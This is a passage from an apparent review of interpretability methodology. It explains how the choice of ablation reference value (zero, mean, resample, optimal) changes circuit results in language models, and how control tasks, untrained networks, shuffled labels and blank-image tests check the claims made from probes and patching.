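Zero ablation gives an error of 26. Removing the constant 5, which contains no information about the input, accounts for 25 of this, and losing *s* accounts for the other 1. Resampling gives twice the error of mean ablation because it also inserts a new value of *s*, which is wrong half the time. Optimal ablation matches mean ablation here because 5 is the constant with the lowest squared error.

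The same arithmetic applies to any component whose output is copied. If its activation has mean *μ* and variance *σ²*, the errors are *μ² + σ²* for zero ablation, *σ²* for mean ablation and *2σ²* for resampling. Zero and mean ablation should therefore give similar errors when *μ* is close to zero.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports this pattern in language models. The researchers ablated the 1% of units that responded most to a grammatical rule and measured the drop in accuracy. In five model families with average activations near zero, the drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where the averages were often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

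### The reference inputs define the question

Mean and resample ablation remove only what varies across the reference inputs. If every input in the example had *s* = +1, the average would be 6 and both methods would give an error of zero. The component would look useless, even though it is the network's only source of *s*.

The right answer to a research question can depend on the reference value used for ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives an example in a small transformer whose algorithm is known because other researchers compiled it from a program instead of training it. At each position in a string of letters, the model outputs the share of letters so far that are "x". One connection supplies only the position of each letter, and positions are the same in every string. Zero ablation destroys this information,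 so the connection is necessary. Resampling replaces the information with an identical copy from another string, so the connection appears unnecessary.

Earlier researchers had used this model to test three algorithms that search for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that are supposed to perform particular tasks. The algorithms used resampling, but the researchers compared their results with the circuit needed under zero ablation, and all three seemed to miss part of it. All three scored perfectly when Miller and colleagues ran them on connections and compared their results with the circuit needed under resampling.

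Whether a constant should count as part of a component's effect depends on the claim. A network that has lost the constant 5 gives worse answers, so zero ablation correctly measures the effect of deleting the component. Mean ablation instead measures the effect of replacing the component with a fixed vector, which takes almost no computation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) used this difference to shrink GPT-2. On a task of predicting the last letter of an acronym, zero ablation could remove only about 20% of the model before accuracy collapsed. Mean ablation removed 33%, with 100% accuracy. Only two attention heads and all the MLP blocks remained, so constants could replace most of the heads on this task.

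### How the choice changes a circuit's score

The most studied circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Wang and colleagues, who found the circuit, tested it by ablating everything else and measuring how much of the model's preference for the right name survived:

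*faithfulness = (score for "Mary" − score for "John") in the circuit ÷ the same difference in the full model × 100%*

"Interpretability in the Wild" used mean ablation, with averages from similar sentences that contained three different names. The next word in these sentences should also be a name, so the averages preserve whatever makes the model produce one. The test therefore measures how the circuit chooses between names. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for researchers who also want to find the part that makes the model produce a name at all.

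The circuit's original score was 87%. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes to the method, and some versions gave scores above 100% or below 0%:

- Resampling tended to give lower scores than mean ablation.
- Ablating connections between components gave much higher scores than ablating whole components.
- Ablating at every word position gave lower scores than following the positions specified in the circuit.
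- Using more sentences to calculate the averages raised the score.

The circuit's score also depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Suppose the full model's preferences on two prompts are 1 and 9, and the circuit's are 2 and 7. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 4.5 ÷ 5 = 90%, while averaging the two percentages, 200% and 78%, gives 139%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gave substantially higher scores for their circuit. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so a good average could hide many cases where the circuit behaved unlike the model.

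Another of their tests shows why resampling can push accuracy below chance. The model names the sport of a famous football, baseball or basketball player, so guessing gives 33%. Mean-ablating the whole model gave roughly 33% accuracy. Resampling gave 0%, because the replacement activations came from a prompt about a player of a different sport, and the model named that sport instead.

### Optimal ablation

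Li and Janson distinguish two reasons why replacing a component's value can worsen a model's performance. Deletion removes information the model needed. Spoofing adds false information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put the model in a state it never encountered in training.

Li and Janson give the example of a model that chooses between two labels using a single component. If a researcher deletes the component's information, the model can do no better than give each label a probability of 50%, and their measure of loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher spoofs the information by inserting the activation from an input with the other label, the model is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

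Their solution is to choose the constant that does the least damage:

*a\* = the value of a that minimizes the average loss when a replaces A(x)*

The loss is the KL divergence between the original model's predicted probabilities and the ablated model's, which measures how much they differ and is zero when they are identical. The researchers start with the average activation as the constant and adjust it by gradient descent to reduce this loss.

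No other total ablation can give a lower loss than optimal ablation. Zero and mean ablation also use a constant, so they can at best match the optimal one. Resampling uses many values, but each is unrelated to the current input, so its loss is an average of the losses those values would give as constants, which can't be lower than the loss from the optimal constant.

Li and Janson compared the methods on IOI by ablating each attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 separately. They also checked how closely each method's ranking of the components matched the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which they considered the best earlier method when a suitable pair of inputs exists.

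| Ablation | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, a better constant would have avoided about 89% of the loss under zero ablation. Li and Janson attribute this part to spoofing. Since the method minimizes the loss by definition, its lower loss isn't evidence that it describes the model better. The rank correlation is more independent evidence, though using it this way assumes that counterfactual ablation is a good standard.

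Li and Janson found a similar difference for whole circuits. When they searched for IOI circuits with 1,000 connections, the best had 32% lower loss under optimal ablation than under counterfactual ablation, and 88% lower than under resampling. The circuit from Wang and colleagues also compared much better under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss than the original. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer connections had 84% to 85% lower loss than the original. Li and Janson think the original circuit probably does contain the important components, and that the other methods raised its loss through spoofing.

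### The dispute over reference values

There is a serious objection to every choice of reference value. Zero, for example, has no special meaning in most networks. It could reasonably indicate missing information in a network trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero. But Li and Janson note that dropout tends to spread each computation over many components, which makes the network harder to interpret.

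Mean ablation can mislead because the mean may be a value the component never outputs. In the worked example, the component outputs 4 or 6 but never 5. Suppose the next layer computes (*A* − 5)² instead of copying *A*. The result is 1 for every input, so the variation in *A* makes no difference. Mean ablation changes the result to 0 and makes the component look important. Resampling leaves it at 1 and correctly shows that *s* has no effect.

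Resampling always inserts an activation that the component does produce, but the rest of the network is still processing a different input. Li and Janson point out that one neuron's value can usually be predicted almost exactly from others in its layer, so nearly any replacement creates a combination of values that the network never produces by itself. They consider this a problem only if the combination changes later computation in a misleading way.

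*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found off-distribution activations after several common interventions and analysed when they are harmless. The difficult cases are interventions that give the expected answer through a dormant pathway, which the network doesn't normally use. Researchers have shown that this can happen, but they disagree about how often it does in practice.

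Dormant pathways are also the main objection to optimal ablation. Suppose component *A* outputs +1 or −1, component *B* always outputs the same number as *A*, and a later layer copies *A* unless *A* is above 10, when it copies *B*. The network never uses *B* in normal operation. Optimal ablation can replace *A* with 11, which makes the later layer copy *B*. The answers are then perfect and the loss is zero, even though the network normally relies on *A*.

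This result is correct as a measure of how well the network could perform without *A*, which is how Li and Janson define importance, but wrong as an account of how the network normally gets its answer. They acknowledge that their method may activate mechanisms the model didn't previously use, but they think a model is unlikely to have many spare mechanisms for a complex task, because these would waste capacity. That argument is plausible for complete duplicates but weaker for partial ones, and the compensation described below suggests that partial duplicates are common.

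Researchers can also be tempted to choose the ablation that gives the clearest result. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compares attention heads linked to reasoning with heads from the base model. Mean ablation of either group reduced performance from about 60 to about 50. The researchers chose zero ablation for their main tests, and they interpret a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads in some form. This restriction is right because a difference that appears only under zero ablation may come from the constant part of the heads' output.

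### How much the choice matters in recent studies

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) observes that researchers still often do not state the replacement value and reference inputs explicitly. But some conclusions depend on these choices much less than others.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested circuits for six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. They asked whether a circuit is consistent, meaning that the same parts matter across examples of a task, and whether it is specific, meaning that ablating it harms its own task more than others. Some circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and others of individual neurons. They found the circuits with two automated methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

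The main experiments used zero ablation. Circuits made of heads and blocks were consistent but not specific, and the reverse was true of neuron circuits. For example, with EAP-IG, a task's shared circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's own circuit when made of heads and blocks, but only 3.9% when made of neurons.

They then repeated the ablations using averages over altered versions of the task's prompts. The specificity gap below is how many more percentage points of accuracy the model lost on a task when they ablated that task's own circuit than when they ablated other tasks' circuits. Necessity is how much more accuracy the model lost when they ablated the circuit than when they ablated random parts of the same number and type, as a share of its original accuracy.

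| Circuits | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Heads and blocks, RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Neurons, RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The conclusions about specificity and necessity held, although some numbers changed. In one Llama model, the necessity of RelP neuron circuits fell from 0.49 to 0.36. The search method affected the results far more than the ablation did, as the table shows for the necessity of heads and blocks. The researchers didn't repeat the tests with resampling or optimal ablation.

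This stability is compatible with the results from Miller and colleagues. Li and Subramani ablated only the circuit, whereas Miller and colleagues ablated everything outside it, which replaces far more of the network and gives the reference value more opportunity to affect the result.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports results for removing a set of components and for keeping only that set. With the components removed, the results under zero, mean and resample ablation were within seven percentage points of one another. With only those components kept, the model's prediction survived in 33% of cases under zero ablation, 5% under mean ablation and 3% under resample ablation. Zero ablation scored highest because it also deleted the components that had been suppressing the answer.

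*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) gives a similar warning about tests that keep a few heads and set the rest to zero. A high score can mean that the model has redundant heads, or that the ablation removed heads that were interfering, so it isn't good evidence that the selected heads are responsible for the model's performance.

The choice of reference value usually matters less when only a few components are removed. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B reduced performance on school mathematics problems by 40.6 with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation. Removing five random heads, as a negative control, reduced it by about 6. The gap between the two ablation methods was much smaller than the gap between the selected and random heads.

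Different reference values can lead to different results. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, trained a program to find connections in GPT-2 whose removal would make its writing less toxic. It cut 12 connections with zero ablation and 84 with mean ablation for a similar effect, though the training settings also differed slightly. The choice of reference value can also change how methods for finding important components rank. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient-based methods that did well when the replacements came from other inputs did much worse under zero ablation.

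### Compensation after ablation

A component can also look unimportant because others make up for its loss. In the simplest case, two components provide the same information and either is enough. Ablating either one alone then has no effect, but ablating both would make the network fail.

Replacing an activation with one from another input can change a model's answer even when setting it to zero does not. Suppose a model answers "no" when a total is below zero, and two components contribute −0.5 each. Setting one to zero leaves −0.5, so the answer is still "no". Replacing it with +1 from an input where the answer is "yes" gives a total of +0.5, and the answer changes. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, for any number of components from two upwards, there can be cases where replacing any one of them changes the answer but setting any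 one to zero does not.

Compensation in language models often involves later components whose output changes after the ablation, an effect called self-repair. Researchers first found it in the IOI circuit. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that ablating the three main heads that copy the correct name to the output causes some later heads to copy that name more, or suppress it less, which partly restores the model's preference for it.

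Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect on ordinary text by comparing two numbers. A head's direct effect is the amount it adds by itself to the model's score for the correct next word. The other number is the change in the final score after ablation:

*self-repair = change in the final score − change in the head's direct effect*

For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A study that reported only the drop of 0.2 would underestimate the head's normal contribution.

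Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later heads across several families of models. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between words that the direct effects of some heads hardly predicted the result of ablating them. On some words, the model did better without the head.

Self-repair, in which a network compensates for an ablated component, is partly caused by rescaling. Before a model scores the possible next words, it divides the running total of its components' outputs by a number proportional to the total's length. Suppose the total is (4, 3), where the first number favours the correct word. Its length is 5, so the word's score is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Removing a head that contributed (1, 3) leaves (3, 0), which has a length of 3, so the score rises to 1 even though the head favoured the correct word. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may explain about 30% of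 self-repair. They also found that zero ablation can affect rescaling more than mean or resample ablation does, so the reference value partly determines how much compensation a researcher sees.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later components can seem to compensate for damage without switching on in response to it. Suppose one component adds 4 to the correct answer, and a later one always subtracts half of whatever the first adds. The total is 4 − 2 = 2. If the first component is set to zero, the second subtracts nothing, so the total falls to 0, a drop of 2 instead of 4. The second component seems to have compensated for half the damage, although it followed the same rule throughout.

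To test this, they gave four language models true and false statements that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' activations by a measured dose, *λ*, where +1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation for the opposite statement and 0 is the midpoint. They predicted that a later component's contribution would follow a straight line:

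*contribution = constant + γλ*

A negative *γ* means that the later component opposes the main neurons, as in the example. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to the results at three doses also predicted the results at two doses in between fairly well. This supports a fixed rule over a backup that switches on at some threshold, at least for this task. The researchers chose components whose weights were linked to words for true and false, so the proportions may not hold for a model's other components. The straight line also stopped fitting beyond *λ* = −1.

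Each of the usual ablations corresponds to a dose on this scale, though not one that anybody chose. In the example with 5 + *s*, mean ablation is a dose of 0 and resampling is a dose of +1 or −1. Zero ablation is a dose of −5 when *s* is +1 and +5 when *s* is −1. Both are far outside the range that the network normally produces, so zero ablation may affect later components very differently than the loss of *s* alone would.

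A small drop after a single ablation is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a component. To check whether later components compensate for the ablation, a researcher can hold them at their original outputs while ablating the earlier one. In the example where one component subtracts half of what another adds, the total then falls by the full 4. If the researcher suspects that some components are duplicates, they can ablate them together as well as separately, and compare the joint effect with that of ablating random groups of the same size.

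## Testing probes with emptied inputs, arbitrary labels and untrained networks

Ablation tests whether a network depends on an activation. A probe tests a more basic claim, that the activation contains a certain piece of information in readable form. The usual evidence is that the probe predicts the information much better than chance, but it can do this in other ways:

| How the probe succeeds | Example | Control |
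|---|---|---|
| It learns the task from its own training examples | It memorizes that "table" is a noun | Arbitrary labels |
| It reads the template, length or position | The negative reviews are longer | An emptied input, or labels shuffled within each position |
| It reads which words are present, which even a random network preserves | The activation at "table" differs from the one at "run" | A network with random weights |

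A probe can memorize words only if the activations show which word is which, so researchers often need more than one of these controls.

### Arbitrary labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. To find out how much the probes could learn by themselves, they created a control task in which each word in the vocabulary had a random tag, drawn from the 45 real ones and kept in every sentence. For example, "the" might always count as a plural noun.

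If every occurrence of a word had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels in new sentences. A probe can learn a control task, because the same words return with the same tags, but it has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. Grammar is no help. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the gap between the two scores:

*selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task*

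The results for ELMo's first layer, in percent, were:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes were equally good at the real task, but the two largest were almost as good at the arbitrary one. Their 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because they could have memorized the real tags, though this result doesn't show that they did. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 made the probe much more selective and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe, didn't help, and reduced the selectivity of the two-layer probe from 4.2 to 3.4.

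A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. It scored 93.0% on a control task in which each word was randomly assigned to point to itself, the first word or the last word, and kept that assignment wherever it appeared.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to using control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorization, which makes it quite unlike the task it is supposed to match.

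Selectivity also depends on the activations, not just the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that gets its answers by prompting the model. The probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. Other tests in the same study suggested that it was the most selective. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels must come from the probe and not from the activations. But activations that make words easy to identify also make arbitrary tags easier to memorize.

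One alternative is to measure how difficult the labels are to learn from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that memorizes thousands of separate words needs many bits, even if it is as accurate as one that found a simple rule. The paper reports that, unlike selectivity, this measure doesn't require researchers to tune the probe's size first.

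### Untrained networks

A network with random weights scrambles its input but rarely erases it. Different words still produce different activations, so a probe can learn which scrambled pattern goes with which tag. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, measured how far this gets a probe on part-of-speech tagging. They compared untrained networks with networks trained on several tasks. With a million training examples per network, some of the accuracies, in percent, were:

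| Training | Input layer | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2 | 93.7 | 90.5 |
| Language modelling in both directions | 90.2 | 96.1 | 96.4 |
| Translation | 90.0 | 95.7 | 95.6 |
| Reproducing the input | 89.6 | 92.4 | 80.8 |
| Predicting a neighbouring sentence | 89.9 | 88.6 | 44.3 |

The input layer represents each word separately, so its 90% shows how well a probe can do without context. The untrained network's first layer scored higher, probably because it mixes in neighbouring words, which help show whether "love" is a noun or a verb. A score of 96.4% is far above random guessing but only 2.7 points above the untrained network's best layer.

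Two of the trained networks did worse than the untrained one, though, presumably because they had discarded information that their task didn't need. A network that fails to beat an untrained one may therefore still have learned a lot in training.

Hewitt and Liang found a case of this by combining both controls. They ran an untrained network on ELMo's word vectors, which ELMo had learned but which contain nothing about context, and used linear probes throughout:

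| Activations | Accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 |

The probe predicted the real tags only slightly more accurately from ELMo's second layer than from the untrained network. But arbitrary tags were much harder to memorize from the second layer, so the probe had less access to word identity there. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the probe must have relied on something ELMo had learned about context. Similarly, Zhang and Bowman found that trained networks did much better than untrained ones when the probes had fewer training examples, and so less opportunity to memorize.

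These results also limit what researchers can conclude from high selectivity. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. The untrained network had a selectivity of 20.6, although it had learned nothing about how words combine. Its word vectors probably encoded something about parts of speech, but a researcher would have been wrong to attribute the result to the network's processing of the sentence. The same mistake is possible with the random BERT described earlier, a more modern network whose layers predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

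### Template, length and position

A probe that relies on input length or layout can still pass the ordinary shuffled-label control. One solution is to shuffle labels only among inputs with the same length or layout.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controlled for position. It inserted activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run of the model and trained probes to predict which insertions would produce the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning produced it more often than later ones, so a probe could do well using only an activation's position.

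One of the study's two controls gave all activations from the same position the same random label, so a probe could learn the labels only by identifying the position. The other shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. This preserved the success rate at each position but broke any link between the labels and what the individual activations contained.

The study scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than their counterparts with labels shuffled within positions. The average gap was 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so position alone can't explain the probes' scores.

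*Learning to Read Out* (2026) applied a similar control to word categories in a small language model. It shuffled labels among words matched for frequency, length and several other properties, and also trained a probe on those properties alone. With 20 shuffles per category, the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a real category that scored higher than every shuffle would only just pass the usual 5% threshold.

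Researchers can also train a classifier directly on the text, without the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared probes for unsafe prompts with classifiers given only word counts, short character sequences, or prompt length in characters. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used character sequences alongside shuffled labels, and *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used prompt length and special tokens.

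If a classifier using only word counts scores well, the probe's accuracy is poor evidence that the model has the concept, because recognizing a few words would be enough. The model could still have the concept, since any information it has about the prompt must also come from the text. The probe and the word-count classifier may also differ on prompts where the words are misleading, such as a harmless question about how to kill a computer process.

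### Factual prompts without their subject

Another way to test a model for factual knowledge is to have it fill in the blank in a sentence such as "Marie Curie was born in ___." LAMA is a large collection of such prompts. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao and colleagues (2021) removed the subject from these prompts, so that the model had to predict where an unnamed person was born. In more than half of the relations tested, such as place of birth, the predictions correlated above 0.6 with those for the full prompts.

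The wording of the prompt therefore already determined much of the output. But a similar overall pattern of answers doesn't prove that a model is guessing. If most people in a collection were born in London, a model that knew every birthplace would also answer "London" most often. Cao and colleagues addressed this with WIKI-UNI, a collection in which every answer is equally common. Models were less accurate on it than on LAMA, which suggests that some of their success on LAMA came from guessing common answers.

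Researchers can raise scores on LAMA by learning better prompts from training examples, but a learned prompt can memorize answers just as a large probe can, which is the problem that control tasks address. *KAMEL* (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022) recounts that learned prompts and similar techniques raised performance to 48.6%, but that the study reporting this score also found that some of the success came from recalling the training examples.

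### Patching on a blank canvas

A vision-language model usually receives an image before the question about it, so the activation at a word like "dog" in the question can contain information about where the dog is. In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, Wang and Xu (2026) tested whether this information affects the model's answer.

They asked models which quarter of a photo an object was in, with four lettered options. For each quarter, they averaged the activations at the object's word over photos with the object in that quarter. To push the model from the true answer towards another one, they added the difference between two averages:

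*h ← h + 5 × (average for the target quarter − average for the true quarter)*

The averages never included the photo being tested. The effect was the share of cases in which the model gave the target answer, minus that share when a random vector of the same size was added.

Wang and Xu used 50 photos per quarter and tried all three wrong answers for each photo, for 600 trials per model. At layer 16, the effect was +0.156 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and +0.168 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. This means the direction produced the target answer about 94 more times than random vectors did in Qwen, and about 101 more times in LLaVA.

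The averages might reflect the questions instead of the photos, because a description such as "the man on the left" would give away the position, and some objects, such as clouds, are usually near the top. Wang and Xu therefore replaced the photos with a uniform grey canvas and added the same kind of vector. They reasoned that if the vector worked through language alone, it should still change the answers.

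The effect fell to within about 0.04 of zero in both models. The vector also normally raised the model's score for the target answer, by 1.25 in Qwen and 0.86 in LLaVA, but on the blank canvas it changed the score by less than 0.1 in either direction. The second measure matters because a vector can raise an answer's score without making it the model's first choice.

The blank test used only 20 examples per quarter. The original estimates used more examples and had 95% intervals of about ±0.035. If the variation was similar, the intervals for the blank test would be about ±0.055. The results are compatible with little or no effect on a blank canvas, but not with the original effect.

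| Explanation | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any large change affects the answer | Random vector of the same size | Subtracted from every effect |
| Any spatial direction works | Direction for the wrong axis | −0.018 to +0.031 |
| Any word works | Correct direction at a different word | −0.017 to +0.006 |
| The vector works without the photo | Grey canvas | Within about 0.04 of zero |

The grey canvas result is good evidence that the vector doesn't push the model towards an answer regardless of the image, but weaker evidence that the vector represents what the model detected in the image. A vector that represented "top left" might be expected to work on a blank canvas too, perhaps even better, because there would be no photo to conflict with it. The grey canvas may also have put the models in such an unusual state that no spatial vector would have worked.

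It would help to repeat the test with an unrelated photo, which removes the object but is much more ordinary than a grey canvas. If the vector works with the unrelated photo, the grey canvas probably disrupted the model. It would also help to calculate new averages from runs with a blank canvas, where any differences between quarters must come from the questions. If vectors made from those averages changed the answers on real photos, language could explain at least part of the original effect.

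### A grey image is not the same as no image

In *Ill-Posed by Design*, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that grey images can be disruptive. They asked 12 vision-language models to estimate the sizes of objects in photos and counted an estimate as correct if it was within 10% of the true size. A single photo doesn't determine an object's size, but a model can often guess it from knowing what the object is. To measure this guessing, they compared the models' estimates when given the real photo, a uniform grey image, or no image.

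On 10,482 questions about everyday objects, some of the accuracies, in percent, were:

| Model | Photo | Grey image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 43.6 | 1.2 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 38.9 | 2.8 | 22.5 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 30.3 | 21.6 | 24.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 20.8 | 14.9 | 17.0 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 9.0 | 11.7 | 16.7 |

The photo appears to give Qwen3.5-397B an advantage of 42.4 points when compared with a grey image, but the advantage is 13.3 points when compared with no image. A grey image provides no more information about a chair than no image does, so the extra loss must come from how the model responds to it. For example, the model may treat the grey image as a sign that the question has no answer.

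Leaving out the image isn't always possible, however. Molmo-7B-D gave empty responses without one, so Meivar and colleagues used the grey image. LLaVA-v1.6 had the opposite problem, giving a usable number for only one of 331 questions with a grey image. Meivar and colleagues treat the missing image as the main control and the grey image as a substitute when a model doesn't answer without one.

For questions about particular objects, they also used a more closely matched control. They greyed out everything except the object and compared the result with an image where only a random rectangle of the same area was visible. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 33.0% with the object visible, 17.0% with the random rectangle and 11.1% with a different object from the photo. All three images were mostly grey, so the grey is unlikely to explain the differences in score.

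### Mirage probes

Some vision-language models describe an X-ray in detail without being given one. Researchers call this a mirage. The same models may also ignore images they are given, but this is hard to tell from the answer alone.

Comparing activations with and without the image gives a rough indication of how much an answer relies on it. Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026), in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, found that removing the image changed the activations more for correct and confident answers than for incorrect and uncertain ones. This would be expected if the correct and confident answers relied more on the image. But the size of a change doesn't show what information was lost, and removing an image also shortens the input, which could itself change the activations.

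Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, trained probes to detect answers that didn't depend on the image. They ran each question with and without its image and labelled the answer given with the image:

- It was a mirage if both runs gave the same answer in similar words.
- It was not a mirage if the model, without the image, expressed uncertainty or said that it couldn't answer.
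- They discarded unclear cases, such as when the model confidently gave a different answer without the image.

Mirages might be more common for certain topics or styles of question, so a probe could learn to detect the topic or style instead of the mirage. To prevent this, the researchers had another language model rephrase each question in four ways. If some versions led to a mirage and others didn't, they took one of each, which gave them two examples with the same image and nearly the same question but different labels.

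They trained linear probes on two kinds of activation. The first came from the run with the image. The second was the difference between the two runs:

*Δh = activation with the image − activation without the image*

The probes read the running total of the layers' outputs. A simple classifier trained on the words of the model's responses served as a control. The table shows the percentage accuracies on the paired examples, where guessing gives 50%.

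| Questions | Model | With image | Difference | Words alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | Ovis2.5-2B | 75.0 | 97.4 | 61.9 |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | Qwen3-32B-VL | 72.0 | 96.0 | 59.1 |
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | Ovis2.5-2B | 65.0 | 90.8 | 57.7 |
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | Qwen3-32B-VL | 57.8 | 79.4 | 54.8 |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | Ovis2.5-2B | 68.0 | 71.0 | 66.7 |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | Qwen3-32B-VL | 57.2 | 76.2 | 45.5 |

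The difference probes look best, but this is partly because the labels depend on how the model responds without the image, and the difference includes its activations from that run. A probe could do well by detecting that the model, when run without the image, was about to say it couldn't see anything. This may be useful for detecting mirages, but it isn't evidence that activations from the run with the image show whether the model relied on the image.

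The probes that used only the run with the image are better evidence. On the radiology questions, they scored about 13 points higher than the word baseline in both models. Elsewhere the advantage was sometimes only one to three points, which is small for test sets of at most 100 examples. The researchers also chose the best of three ways to average activations over tokens, which favours the probes slightly. Repeating that selection with shuffled labels would show by how much.

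The pairing was essential. Across all the labelled examples, which did not have to be paired, predictions based on the words alone scored higher than these linear probes on every set of questions in both models. For Qwen on radiology, the word-based predictions scored 77.1% and the probe 61.4%. A researcher who reported only the probe's score could have mistaken a difference in wording for a representation of mirages.

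Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two causes. In some cases, the model answers from the text alone. In others, it may form an internal representation of an image that isn't there. To measure how much the text helps, they compared the model's probability for the correct answer after the question with its probability after a null prompt, "What is the answer?":

*PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | null prompt)*

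In Ovis, this averaged 1.20 for MMMU-Pro, which means the correct answer was about 3.3 times as likely with the question. For radiology it averaged −0.41, so the question made the correct answer about a third less likely. The researchers hypothesize that radiology mirages are therefore more likely to involve an imagined image, but their evidence is correlational. The null prompt also has a different format from the questions, which may explain some of the difference in probability.

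### An artifact or an expectation?

If a model can represent an image that isn't there, a probe's success on an emptied input isn't necessarily an artifact. In the sentiment example, the probe scored 65% after the researcher deleted the reviews. The probe may have learned which titles and websites go with negative labels. But the model may also recognize the title of a famous film, predict a favorable review and represent "positive" before any review appears. In that case, the probe detects a real representation of sentiment, though not of the deleted review's sentiment.

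Models have expectations that affect their answers. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) studied images that contradict what a model expects, such as a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder instead of a parrot. They measured how strong each expectation was without the image, and how often the model gave the answer the image supported. In ten of eleven models, a stronger expectation reliably made the model less likely to give that answer.

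The researchers also changed the expectations by adding a few words before the statement the model had to complete. In the three LLaVA models they tested, answers shifted in the predicted direction. So the result with no image measured something that also influenced the model when the image was present. But the strength of the expectation and the clarity of the image together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation the researchers were trying to predict.

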